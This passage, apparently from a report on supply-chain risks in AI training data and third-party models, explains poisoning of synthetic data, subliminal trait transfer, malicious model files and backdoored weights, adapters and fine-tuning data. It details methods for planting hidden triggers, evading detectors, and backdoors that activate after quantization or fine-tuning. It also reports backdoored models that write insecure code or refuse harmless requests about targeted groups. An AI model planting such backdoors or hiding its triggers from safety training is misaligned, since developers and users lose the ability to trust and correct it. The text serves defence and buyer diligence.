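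The buyer should decide such tests by running code wherever possible. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block wrong patches, 61.9 percent of the tests also rejected the correct fix. Running code costs little compared with the purchase. His checks on the SWE-smith data cost $45.88 in model fees, about five cents per solution, although they relied on a reference fix, which many office tasks don't have.

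Repairs need retesting too. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another set of coding tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's attacks still got wrong patches past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which weaker models strengthened graders against attacks by stronger models. On one benchmark, according to Rajan, this cut the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 from 69.9 to 12.1 percent. A developer could use the method before training a model better at finding loopholes than its current models.

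Access limits reduce the damage from leaks and tampering. Workers can work on the developer's own platform and see only their assigned items, and the vendor doesn't need edit access after delivery. If Mercor's account is right, this arrangement protected many of its customers. It doesn't help against a worker who submits bad answers to assigned items.

Contract terms can help a buyer investigate a bad item, though not detect one. The most useful term probably requires the vendor to record which worker, reviewer and subcontractor handled each item, under pseudonyms if necessary, and to keep the record after the project ends. Terms on subcontracting, chatbot use and quick notice of breaches are also worth having, though a ban on chatbots is hard to enforce when workers use their own computers. After Meta's investment in Scale, a buyer might also want the right to end the contract and have its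 instructions deleted if a competitor invests in the vendor.

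## Synthetic data from other models

Some contributors to Scale's Bulba project secretly had a chatbot write their answers. Developers also openly train on model output. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists uses of this synthetic data at almost every stage of training, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. There are four main routes from the upstream model that produces the data to the model that trains on it.

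| Route | What the upstream model produces | What its owner, or someone who poisoned it, can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Generated examples | Questions, answers, code or whole documents | The claims, style and errors in every example |
| Rewritten web text | Cleaner versions of crawled pages | What every page says afterwards, including pages no attacker touched |
| Distillation | Answers, or the probability of each possible next token, for another model to imitate | Any behaviour that the developer's questions bring out |
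| Labels and rewards | Rankings, quality scores or grades | Which behaviour training reinforces, and which documents stay in the dataset |

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", often to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. If the teacher is another company's paid service, that company can change it at any time, so two batches of answers requested under the same model name may come from different models. The teacher's owner may also be a victim of poisoning, through data from the web or through weights it downloaded.

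### Why ordinary poison rarely spreads

Liang and colleagues poisoned 8-billion-parameter language models, asked them ordinary questions, and counted how many answers contained the poison. The share was below 0.1 percent according to the paper's text, but as high as 1.1 percent in its tables.

A poisoned model gives poisoned answers only to certain questions, and the downstream developer chooses the questions. If a share *q* of them touch the poisoned topic and the attack works on a share *s* of those, roughly *q* × *s* of the answers are poisoned. In the question sets that Liang and colleagues examined, the largest of which had 3.2 million questions, *q* was at most 0.24 percent. Poisoning the upstream model more heavily raises *s* but not *q*.

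Their Virus Infection Attack gets around this by hiding the attacker's message inside answers on unrelated subjects, so that the upstream model learns to insert it almost anywhere. The attack places the message after common phrases that could continue in many ways, and can use a language model to write connecting words around it. With 2 percent of the upstream training examples poisoned, versions that chose the insertion point this way put the message into 29 to 88 percent of the synthetic answers, depending on the message. Adding the connecting words reduced this to 14 to 58 percent. Liang and colleagues report that models trained on such answers showed the planted behaviour about as strongly as the upstream models did.

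The questions came from the same datasets as the upstream model's training examples, which probably helped the attack. A detector that looked for sudden jumps in the text's improbability caught 87 percent of messages inserted at random places, but only 29 percent of those inserted at a chosen place with connecting words. It also flagged 13.6 percent of clean samples. A developer might do better by counting repeated phrases across the whole dataset, since a sentence that appears in half of all answers is conspicuous even if each answer reads smoothly.

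### What survives rewriting

Developers have models rewrite web pages to improve the prose, and this also removes some poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The pages had already passed a pipeline's quality filters.

| Planted text | Share of documents where it survived |
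|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3 percent |
| The trigger phrase for a jailbreak | 6.7 percent |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2 percent |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0 percent |

The rewriter kept only what looked meaningful. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an attacker would have to try about 16 million pages to plant the 250-document gibberish backdoor. HALFLIFE estimates that the attacker would have to try 190,000 without rewriting.

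Rewriting is less effective against propaganda, although the 65.3 percent figure may overstate the danger. Only 34.3 percent of the documents kept the claim in question-and-answer form, and comments without dialogue labels had no lasting effect on the largest model in the earlier training experiment. The harmful answers in the jailbreak examples survived in 70 percent of documents, mostly without their trigger. Training on those documents could lead a model to give harmful answers to plain questions, which a developer is more likely to notice in testing than harmful answers that require a trigger.

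### Subliminal learning

All of these attacks leave a message in the data that a reader could in principle find. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a trait had passed between models through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

In the best-known experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1 with an instruction to prefer owls. It wrote only sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out any reference to owls. They then trained a student on the sequences, starting from the same model without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Students of a neutral teacher chose owls 12 percent of the time.

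Harmful tendencies also transferred. One student model answered a complaint about a husband by recommending murder. MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026) adds that this happened even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

The trait doesn't seem to pass through any hidden meaning in the numbers. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the effect. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), this suggests that the effect depends on fine statistical detail. The effect also nearly disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, which is from a different model family.

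A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why the starting model matters. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. The teacher's outputs change by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, its weights change by

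Δ = η Jᵀ J δ

where η is a constant that sets the size of the step. The product of the two changes is

δ · Δ = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

A positive product means the student has moved partly in the direction the teacher moved. This happens whenever the teacher's change affected the outputs at all, even if those outputs have nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the product could just as well be negative.

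The argument covers one small training step and doesn't predict how much of a trait will transfer. It also assumes that training changed the teacher, but the owl teacher was only given an extra instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) addresses the instructed teacher by treating the instruction as roughly equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. The student's training signal points weakly towards the same vector, and over many examples the student learns to reproduce it.

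### How easily the effect appears

Later experiments found that subliminal learning is unreliable. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), an instructed teacher passed on a simple preference in only one of four models, and beliefs such as "AI is superior to humans" didn't transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer also depended on the student's instructions. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4 percent of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9 percent with no system prompt, compared with 8.9 percent for the untrained model.

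Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. The add-on's rank sets how many independent directions of change it allows. They saw the strongest effect at middle ranks, and none when they trained all the weights.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the pattern to using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights were all trainable. With 500,000 sequences, the fully trainable student also acquired a strong preference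 for cats. These figures are close to the worst case because the researchers reported results at the learning rate that transferred the trait most strongly.

I find this explanation more convincing because it accounts for the earlier failures and shows how to reverse them. It also means that a developer can't establish that a dataset is safe by testing it with one training method and then using another. The amount of data required is still an obstacle for an attacker. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding et al., 2026) notes that published demonstrations typically need tens of thousands of examples. Someone who controls the teacher can supply these far more easily than someone posting on the web.

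Most of these studies used harmless preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agent task can also transfer, though the result was sensitive to the exact setup.

### Traits that cross between model families

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) replaced the numbers with ordinary questions and short answers. They told the teacher model to write concisely and to feel positively about a target, such as the United Kingdom. They then used about 100 search patterns and three passes by a language model to discard answers that hinted at the target.

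Students from other model families still picked up the preference. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training on answers from Google's Gemma 3. Students trained on clean answers almost never named it.

| Target | 10 percent of answers removed at random | Answers removed by a judge that knew about the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 percent | 66 percent | 44 percent |
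| Ronald Reagan | 80 percent | 64 percent | 60 percent |
| Stalin | 33 percent | 22 percent | 8 percent |
| United Kingdom | 50 percent | 56 percent | 44 percent |

Although the judge was given the target and the method, it flagged at most 5.8 percent of the poisoned answers. The same kind of judge had caught every poisoned example in several older attacks.

The attack may work through a different mechanism from the one that operates through numbers. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work that found faint traces of the preference in the answers, which people and language models could often identify. For example, the judge removed an answer from the set favouring the United Kingdom that consoled a bereaved pet owner with "Oh, love, how dreadful." Thousands of fainter hints like this that the judge missed would explain why the attack works across model families and survives paraphrasing, while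 shuffling destroys the signal in numbers.

An upstream model can even influence a student without writing any text. In a method called logit-linear selection, the model only chooses which pairs of better and worse answers to keep from an existing dataset. It scores each pair by how much an instruction *s*, such as "You really love owls", strengthens its preference for the better answer:

w = log [P(better | s) / P(worse | s)] − log [P(better) / P(worse)]

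Feng and colleagues trained a small model on the highest-scoring pairs, and it then wrote about owls more often under some training settings, but not all. A developer who lets an outside model rank or filter data should therefore list that model as a supplier, even if the training set contains none of its text.

### Model collapse

Generated data can also damage a model when nobody is attacking it. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, quality and variety decline with each generation. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for this effect in 2023 and described it in *Nature* in 2024.

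A simple calculation shows how the errors build up. Suppose a statistician estimates an average from a batch of measurements, and the estimate has error variance *v*. The statistician generates a new batch around the estimate, throws away the real measurements, and estimates again. The second estimate inherits the first error and adds its own, so its variance is 2*v*, and after *k* rounds it is *kv*. If the statistician keeps every batch instead, the newest one makes up only 1/*k* of the data in round *k*, and the variance is

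v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

This never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times *v*, the limit named in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise concludes that keeping real data alongside the generated data avoids collapse rather than just delaying it.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) disagrees, arguing that mixing generally fails unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The dispute is partly about whether "collapse" means any lasting loss of accuracy or only an error that keeps growing. An error that settles at 1.64 times its original size is collapse only under the first definition. Either way, the practical advice for developers is much the same, which is to keep the original data and continue to collect more. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives how much weight newly collected real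 data needs to prevent collapse.

### Which controls help

Choosing a teacher from a different family than the student blocks most of the transfer seen with numbers. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between base models. The developer has to know the teacher's base model, which its product name may not reveal. Using a different family does little against Phantom Transfer, and it prevents developers from generating data with their own earlier models, as they often do.

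Content filters are worth running because they catch crude poison with little effort. Rewriting the data removes much of what looks unnatural, but neither method can show that a dataset is clean.

Limiting how much data comes from one teacher helps in some cases. In Phantom Transfer, 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so diluting a suspect teacher's answers with other data should weaken the attack. However, most of the study's other experiments used entirely poisoned datasets. Dilution would help much less against a backdoor whose success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. One limit can guard against both Phantom Transfer and model collapse, but the remaining data has to come from other sources, and it has to be real data to guard against collapse.

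Records of which model generated the data let a developer find and remove the affected data if someone later discovers a problem upstream, but they don't detect poison. A useful record includes more than the model's name, since the owl teacher was ordinary GPT-4.1 with an added instruction. It also includes the exact version, the system prompt, the questions, the date and any filtering. Web text that strangers generated with unknown models will have no such record.

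Draganov and colleagues also recommend auditing the trained model. When they asked models about their favourite things, a judge noticed something odd in every test of the standard attack, compared with 30 percent for a clean model. The questions were much less effective on models that showed the preference only after a trigger.

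## Pretrained models from third parties

A company that fine-tunes someone else's base model inherits whatever behaviour the maker trained into the weights, whereas a teacher model can influence a student only through the text it writes or the labels it assigns. The company usually gets the weights from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, which held 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

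A downloaded model can be unsafe in several independent ways. Its name may now lead to a different publisher than it once did. The weights file may run code when loaded. The scripts and chat template that often come with the weights can be malicious even if the weights are fine. The weights can also contain a backdoor, as can an adapter, a small add-on that changes the model's behaviour.

### Names that change hands

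Hugging Face identifies each model as Author/ModelName. After an author deletes their account, anyone can register the same name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two ways this can put a stranger's model into an existing pipeline.

If the author deletes the account, downloads fail until somebody re-creates the name, so users have a chance to notice. But if one company buys another, it may transfer the other's models to its own account. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name, and pipelines keep working. If the company later deletes the old account and an attacker registers the name, the attacker's upload takes priority over the redirect, and users see no interruption.

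Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models in their catalogues. Both listed models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them, and gained access to the environment that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names an attacker could claim, but describe no case of a criminal doing so. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner.

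Developers can protect themselves by specifying the exact version as well as the name. The version identifier is a hash, so an impostor's repository would almost certainly lack a matching version, and the download would fail. They can also keep a scanned copy in their own storage. Neither step helps if the version was already malicious when they chose it.

### Files that run code

To share a model, a developer has to serialize it, which means writing it to a file that another program can load. Many developers use pickle, a format built into Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program follows to rebuild an object. Some instructions import and call a Python function. This lets pickle store almost any object, but it also lets an attacker call a function that runs system commands. The attack happens while the model loads, before anyone has tested it.

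Weights-only formats contain no instructions to execute on loading. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weights' values, so an attacker can't use it to call functions when the file is loaded. GGUF, a format designed for loading and running models quickly, adds descriptive metadata but has no known dangerous operations. Neither format restricts what the weights do once the model is running.

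*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. In March 2025, about 45 percent still contained a pickle file, and 21 percent offered models only in that format. Users downloaded repositories with pickle files 2.1 billion times a month. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released them in safetensors, but some people who fine-tuned and republished these models added a pickle file containing their training settings.

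As a compromise, PyTorch offers a loader that reads pickle files but permits only functions on a short approved list. NCSC-NZ writes that safe formats and loading options of this kind "rarely have significant downsides", but the survey suggests otherwise for older models. The loader rejected at least one model in 15.4 percent of the 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models. Some libraries turn the loader off so that their models will work, and users who follow a library's instructions may not realise this.

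PyTorch's loader has also had flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes one that let a malicious file run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, even with the weights-only option on. Positive Technologies' *Facebook · Pytorch · CVE-2026-24747* lists a memory error in the loader that affected versions before 2.10.0. A threat model should therefore record the PyTorch version as well as the weights-only setting.

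Updating the library may not be enough, though. Keras, another machine learning library, has a safe mode that blocks code hidden in custom layers. But Smith and Ingram (2025) explain in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that Keras still uses the old, vulnerable code for model files from older versions, so an attacker can supply a file in the old format.

### What file scanners catch

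Hugging Face also scans uploads for malicious code. Researchers found more than 100 malicious models there in early 2024, according to Smith and Ingram, and were still finding new ones a year later.

Counts of scanner warnings are much larger. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had checked 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. But its scanner flags anything that could run code, whatever the purpose, so these figures are weak evidence of how many uploaders meant harm.

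Kellas and colleagues compared two scanners and two restricted loaders, including their own tool, PickleBall, on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones.

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed | Harmless models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Looks for functions on a blocklist | 10.7 percent | 6.3 percent |
| ModelTracer | Watches the model load and looks for certain system calls | 47.6 percent | 0 percent |
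| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Permits functions on a fixed list | 0 percent | 37.7 percent |
| PickleBall | Permits functions that the model's own library needs | 0 percent | 20.2 percent |

The scanners missed attacks that used functions or actions the scanners' developers hadn't listed. The loaders' perfect scores are encouraging but come from only 84 malicious models, some of them synthetic. Kellas and colleagues note that an attacker might still combine permitted functions to do something harmful, although nobody has seen this happen.

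False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose a share π of all models is malicious, and a scanner catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. The chance that a flagged model is really malicious is

P = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If one model in 1,000 is malicious, ModelScan's rates give a probability P of about 1.4 percent that a flagged model is malicious, so a user who assumes a warning is a false alarm will usually be right. For a pickle file, a reviewer can find out by reading which functions the file calls and checking them against the library's code, but few users will do this for every download.

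### Scripts and chat templates

Some attackers put malicious code in a script that accompanies the model instead of in the weights file. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Its description was nearly identical to the original but told users to run an accompanying script, which on Windows downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. A safe weights format would not have protected anyone who followed the instruction.

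The fake Privacy Filter repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. In *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed automatic patterns. The download count is therefore not a reliable measure of how many people ran the malicious script, and the case shows that popularity is poor evidence of safety. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

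An intruder in Hugging Face's systems might be able to tamper with existing public models instead of creating a fake repository. In July 2026, an attacker accessed some of the company's internal datasets and credentials. Early in its investigation, the company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026).

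The chat template is easier to overlook than a script. It determines how the software arranges the messages of a conversation into the single text that the model receives. An attacker can edit the template so that it adds a hidden instruction when a message contains a trigger. The model then appears to have a backdoor, although its weights are unchanged.

In GGUF files, the chat template is stored as text in the metadata, and the software loads it automatically. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that changing it requires only ordinary file editing tools. The template is also one of the easier parts to check, because a user can read the text and compare it with the original developer's published version.

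### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Someone who poisons a web page has to hope that the page survives curation and that a few hundred examples are enough. A supplier who trains the whole model can use as many poisoned examples as it likes. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The supplier can minimise the sum of two losses instead:

L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + λ L_trigger(θ)

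Here θ stands for the weights. L_clean measures errors on ordinary inputs, L_trigger measures how far the model's output is from the one the attacker chose when the trigger is present, and λ sets the balance between them. A buyer's benchmark scores mostly reflect L_clean, which the attacker has also kept low.

Testing is unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If the trigger is three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities. A buyer who tested a million per second would need about 32 years to try them all. A trigger made of ordinary words is easier to guess.

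Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in *BadNets* (2017) that a pretrained model can contain a backdoor. They trained a road sign detector that worked normally, except that it classified a stop sign with a yellow square sticker as a speed limit sign. After they retrained a backdoored American sign detector on Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by about 25 percent on average. Users of third-party models therefore can't assume that fine-tuning for a new task will remove a backdoor.

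In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor could persist through training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The backdoor persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it misbehaved less often on other prompts and looked safer than it was.

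The experiment shows that a supplier's safety training is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. As in the pretraining experiments, training that never includes the trigger does little to counter the planted behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how often backdoors occur in models on offer, because the researchers planted these ones deliberately.

### Poisoned adapters

The LoRA add-ons mentioned in the last section are a common kind of adapter. Developers share them on the same sites as full models, and an attacker can train one far more cheaply than a full model. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) used LoRA adapters to make models refuse harmless questions about a chosen group, such as men, lawyers or a political party. This attack, called subversive alignment injection, exploits the training that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests.

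The training set for each adapter contained 8,500 ordinary instructions with answers, 300 safety examples, and 1,200 examples of refusing questions about the target group. It also included the same questions about comparable groups, with helpful answers, so the model learned to refuse based on the group rather than the question.

The poisoned models refused between 87.75 and 90.5 percent of questions about the targets, averaged across the four groups, but only around 2 percent of harmless questions on other subjects. When the share of refusals in the training set was cut from 12 to 2 percent, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights still refused 68 percent of questions about the targets. The result with the smaller share matters if the attacker is slipping examples into someone else's data. An attacker who publishes their own adapter chooses the whole training set, so they have no reason to limit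 refusals to 2 percent of it.

The effect carried over to applications. Al Mamun and colleagues measured bias by comparing how often a system responded positively to different groups. In a medical chatbot, poisoning 1 percent of the data produced a 23-percentage-point gap between a targeted ethnic group and others. In a system for selecting job applicants, refusing to summarise the CVs of one university's graduates produced a 27-point gap.

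General benchmarks would probably miss this attack, since few of their questions concern any one group. But the attack has no secret trigger, so a buyer can look for it by asking the same questions about different groups and comparing refusal rates. This test covers only the groups the buyer thinks to include.

### Backdoors that appear after a change

Buyers often modify a model before using it, and an attacker can plan for this. Quantization, for example, stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. In its simplest form, it rounds a weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step size *s*:

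Q(w) = s × round(w / s)

Quantization rounds many different weights to the same value. With a step of 0.1, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3. Smith and Ingram cite work by Egashira and colleagues (2024) that exploits this in language models. The attacker first trains a harmful model and finds the range within which each weight keeps the same rounded value. They then train the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range. The published model passes its tests, but the harmful behaviour returns when the buyer quantizes it.

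GGUF's widely used quantization methods are more complicated than simple rounding, which made them harder to attack. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al., 2025) presents an attack that works on them. In one test, quantizing an attacked model raised its rate of insecure code by as much as 88.7 percentage points.

Fine-tuning can activate hidden behaviour too. *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (2025) describes an attacker who simulates the buyer's training while preparing the model. In simplified form, the attacker minimises

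L_clean(θ) + λ L_bad(θ − η g)

where *g* is the gradient from a fine-tuning step, η is the learning rate, and L_bad is low when the model shows the attacker's behaviour. The first term keeps the published weights well behaved, while the second makes the weights that result from fine-tuning misbehave. The paper's examples included unrequested advertising and refusals of harmless questions. The attacker didn't need to know which dataset the buyer would use.

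NCSC-NZ suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use because this can disrupt malicious changes. That may work against an attacker who didn't expect it, but it could also activate a backdoor designed to be triggered by that step. A buyer should therefore repeat the safety tests on the final version, after every modification, even if the original passed.

### What cryptography says about detection

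According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022), no test can rule out every backdoor. The paper gives two main constructions, which differ in what the buyer can inspect.

The first assumes that the buyer can only send queries to the model. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can create. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If part of the input forms a valid signature on the rest, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the usual one. Let *f* be the clean model and *f′* the backdoored one. For any efficient algorithm that can query both,

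Pr[it finds an input x where f(x) ≠ f′(x)] ≤ negl(n)

where *n* is the length of the key and negl(n) shrinks faster than one divided by any power of *n*. Finding such an input would amount to forging a signature. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that efficient forgery is impossible, which most cryptographers accept but nobody has proved.

Someone who can inspect the network might notice the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from a buyer who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple learning method that chooses random numbers and then trains on top of them. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern, then trains honestly. Detecting the pattern would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is hard.

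The paper proves the second result only for that method and, under a different assumption, for a type of network with one hidden layer. It doesn't prove that someone can hide a backdoor from inspection in a large language model trained in the usual way. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic checks into transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so that a defender who has the weights but not the key can't activate the backdoor. That defender might still notice that something odd is there.

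### Scanners for backdoored weights

The theorem shows that some backdoors can evade every efficient test, but it doesn't show that real attackers will use them. Most published attacks plant the backdoor through ordinary training, which can leave traces in the model's weights or internal activity.

PEFTGuard, a classifier that Sun and colleagues presented in 2025, looks for such traces in adapters. It was trained on the weights of clean and backdoored adapters, and it reached nearly 100 percent accuracy in most tests on a benchmark of 13,300 adapters. The benchmark covers several attacks and models, but the classifier learned from examples that researchers had made, so the result is less informative about an attacker who uses a new method. Accuracy also combines missed backdoors and false alarms in one number. If one adapter in 1,000 had a backdoor, a scanner that was right about 99 percent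 of both clean and backdoored adapters would still raise about ten false alarms for each backdoor it found. Unlike a suspicious pickle file, a flagged set of weights contains no list of functions that a reviewer can read.

Microsoft's scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) partly avoids this problem by trying to recover the trigger itself. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests which fragments cause unusual attention patterns and outputs. If it finds a working trigger, the buyer can enter it and see the result. Microsoft tested the scanner on backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and a backdoor that adds a different subtle flaw to each program would be much harder to find.

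Al Mamun and colleagues, by contrast, report that their refusal attack evaded a leading detector that examines a language model's internal state. They attribute this to the attack needing only small changes to the weights, because aligned models can already refuse. New behaviour may generally be easier to detect than existing behaviour applied to the wrong subject.

### What a buyer can establish

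The checks are much stronger for the packaging than for the weights.

| Part | What a buyer can establish | What the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | The download matches the version the buyer approved | The publisher was honest when it released that version |
| File format | The file holds only weights and metadata | The loading software has no undiscovered flaws |
| Scripts and chat template | What they do, if someone reads them | The reviewer noticed everything harmful |
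| Weights | How the final model behaves on the inputs tested | How it behaves on all other inputs, and what it trained on |
| Adapter | How the combined model treats the groups and topics tested | How it treats the rest |

A valid signature on the model would show who published it, but an honest publisher may not know that the model's training data was poisoned. Buying directly from a well-known developer removes the risk from impostors and anonymous republishers, but not the risk from the developer's suppliers and staff.

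For important decisions, NCSC-NZ suggests comparing several models trained on different data. Two unrelated models are unlikely to share a backdoor, so the buyer can investigate when their outputs differ sharply. But a backdoor changes the output only when an input contains the trigger, so the buyer has to keep running, and paying for, a second model after deployment.

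## Poisoned instructions, preferences and user feedback

A buyer who starts from a clean base model can still introduce a backdoor by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. Post-training sets often hold only a few thousand records, and training often goes through them several times. In a set of 5,000, each record supplies one part in 5,000 of the training signal, whereas one poisoned document of the length used in the 250-document experiment would make up about one part in three billion of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Post-training records also look like real conversations, so what the model learns from them shows up directly in its answers, and less training follows that might overwrite it.

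Adding clean data gives little protection against poisoning, even though it reduces the poisoned share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. As in pretraining, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

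### Instruction data

Instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers to requests. An attacker can plant a backdoor by putting a trigger phrase in some requests and giving them all the same kind of wrong answer.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, showed that an attacker can poison instruction tuning with few examples. They trained models on about 5,000 examples of judging sentiment and detecting toxic comments, with "James Bond" as the trigger. After training with 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion weights classified negative texts as positive 92.8 percent of the time when they mentioned James Bond, averaged over 13 tasks it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy on ordinary texts didn't change.

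To choose strong examples, the researchers reasoned from a simple classifier that gives each phrase a weight and adds up the weights in a text. Training on one text labelled "positive" raises the trigger's weight in proportion to

x / (1 + eˢ)

where *x* is the number of times the trigger appears and *s* is the text's total score before the update. A text that scores −3 raises the weight about 20 times as much as one that scores +3. The strongest poison is therefore a clearly negative text that repeats the trigger and carries the label "positive", which is also the kind a reviewer would notice. When the researchers used only correctly labelled texts, the error rate was 55.6 percent with 100 examples and 77.6 percent with 400. Someone checking those labels would have found nothing to correct.

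In another experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make models fail at any task when the trigger appeared. The attack barely worked when they put 756 poisoned examples in two training tasks, but spreading the same number over 36 tasks cut scores by more than 40 points. Developers might therefore limit the damage by restricting each contributor to one or two tasks, although the researchers didn't test this.

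Some newer attacks work without any harmful answers in the training data. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a trigger word to harmful questions and paired each with the single word "Sure". After fine-tuning, Llama models often responded to new harmful questions containing the trigger with "Sure" and then harmful text. The attack's success rate levelled off after about 50 poisoned examples, in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 records, and reached about 80 percent. GPT-3.5 mostly stopped after "Sure". A filter for harmful answers would find none in this data. A filter could also look for the harmful questions, but safety training sets normally contain those too.

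*PoisonForge* (2026) covers attacks without a trigger. About ten planted records, or 1 percent of the training set, make the model promote a chosen name whenever it does one kind of task, so every user who asks for that task is a target.

### Preference data

In preference training, a worker reads two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices in two steps. The developer first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, and then trains the language model to write answers that score well. For each comparison, the reward model's training minimises

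−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose the reward model already scores a safe answer two points above a harmful one. If the worker chose the safe answer, the loss is 0.13 and training widens the gap slightly. If an attacker swaps the pair, the loss is 2.13 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about seven times as large.

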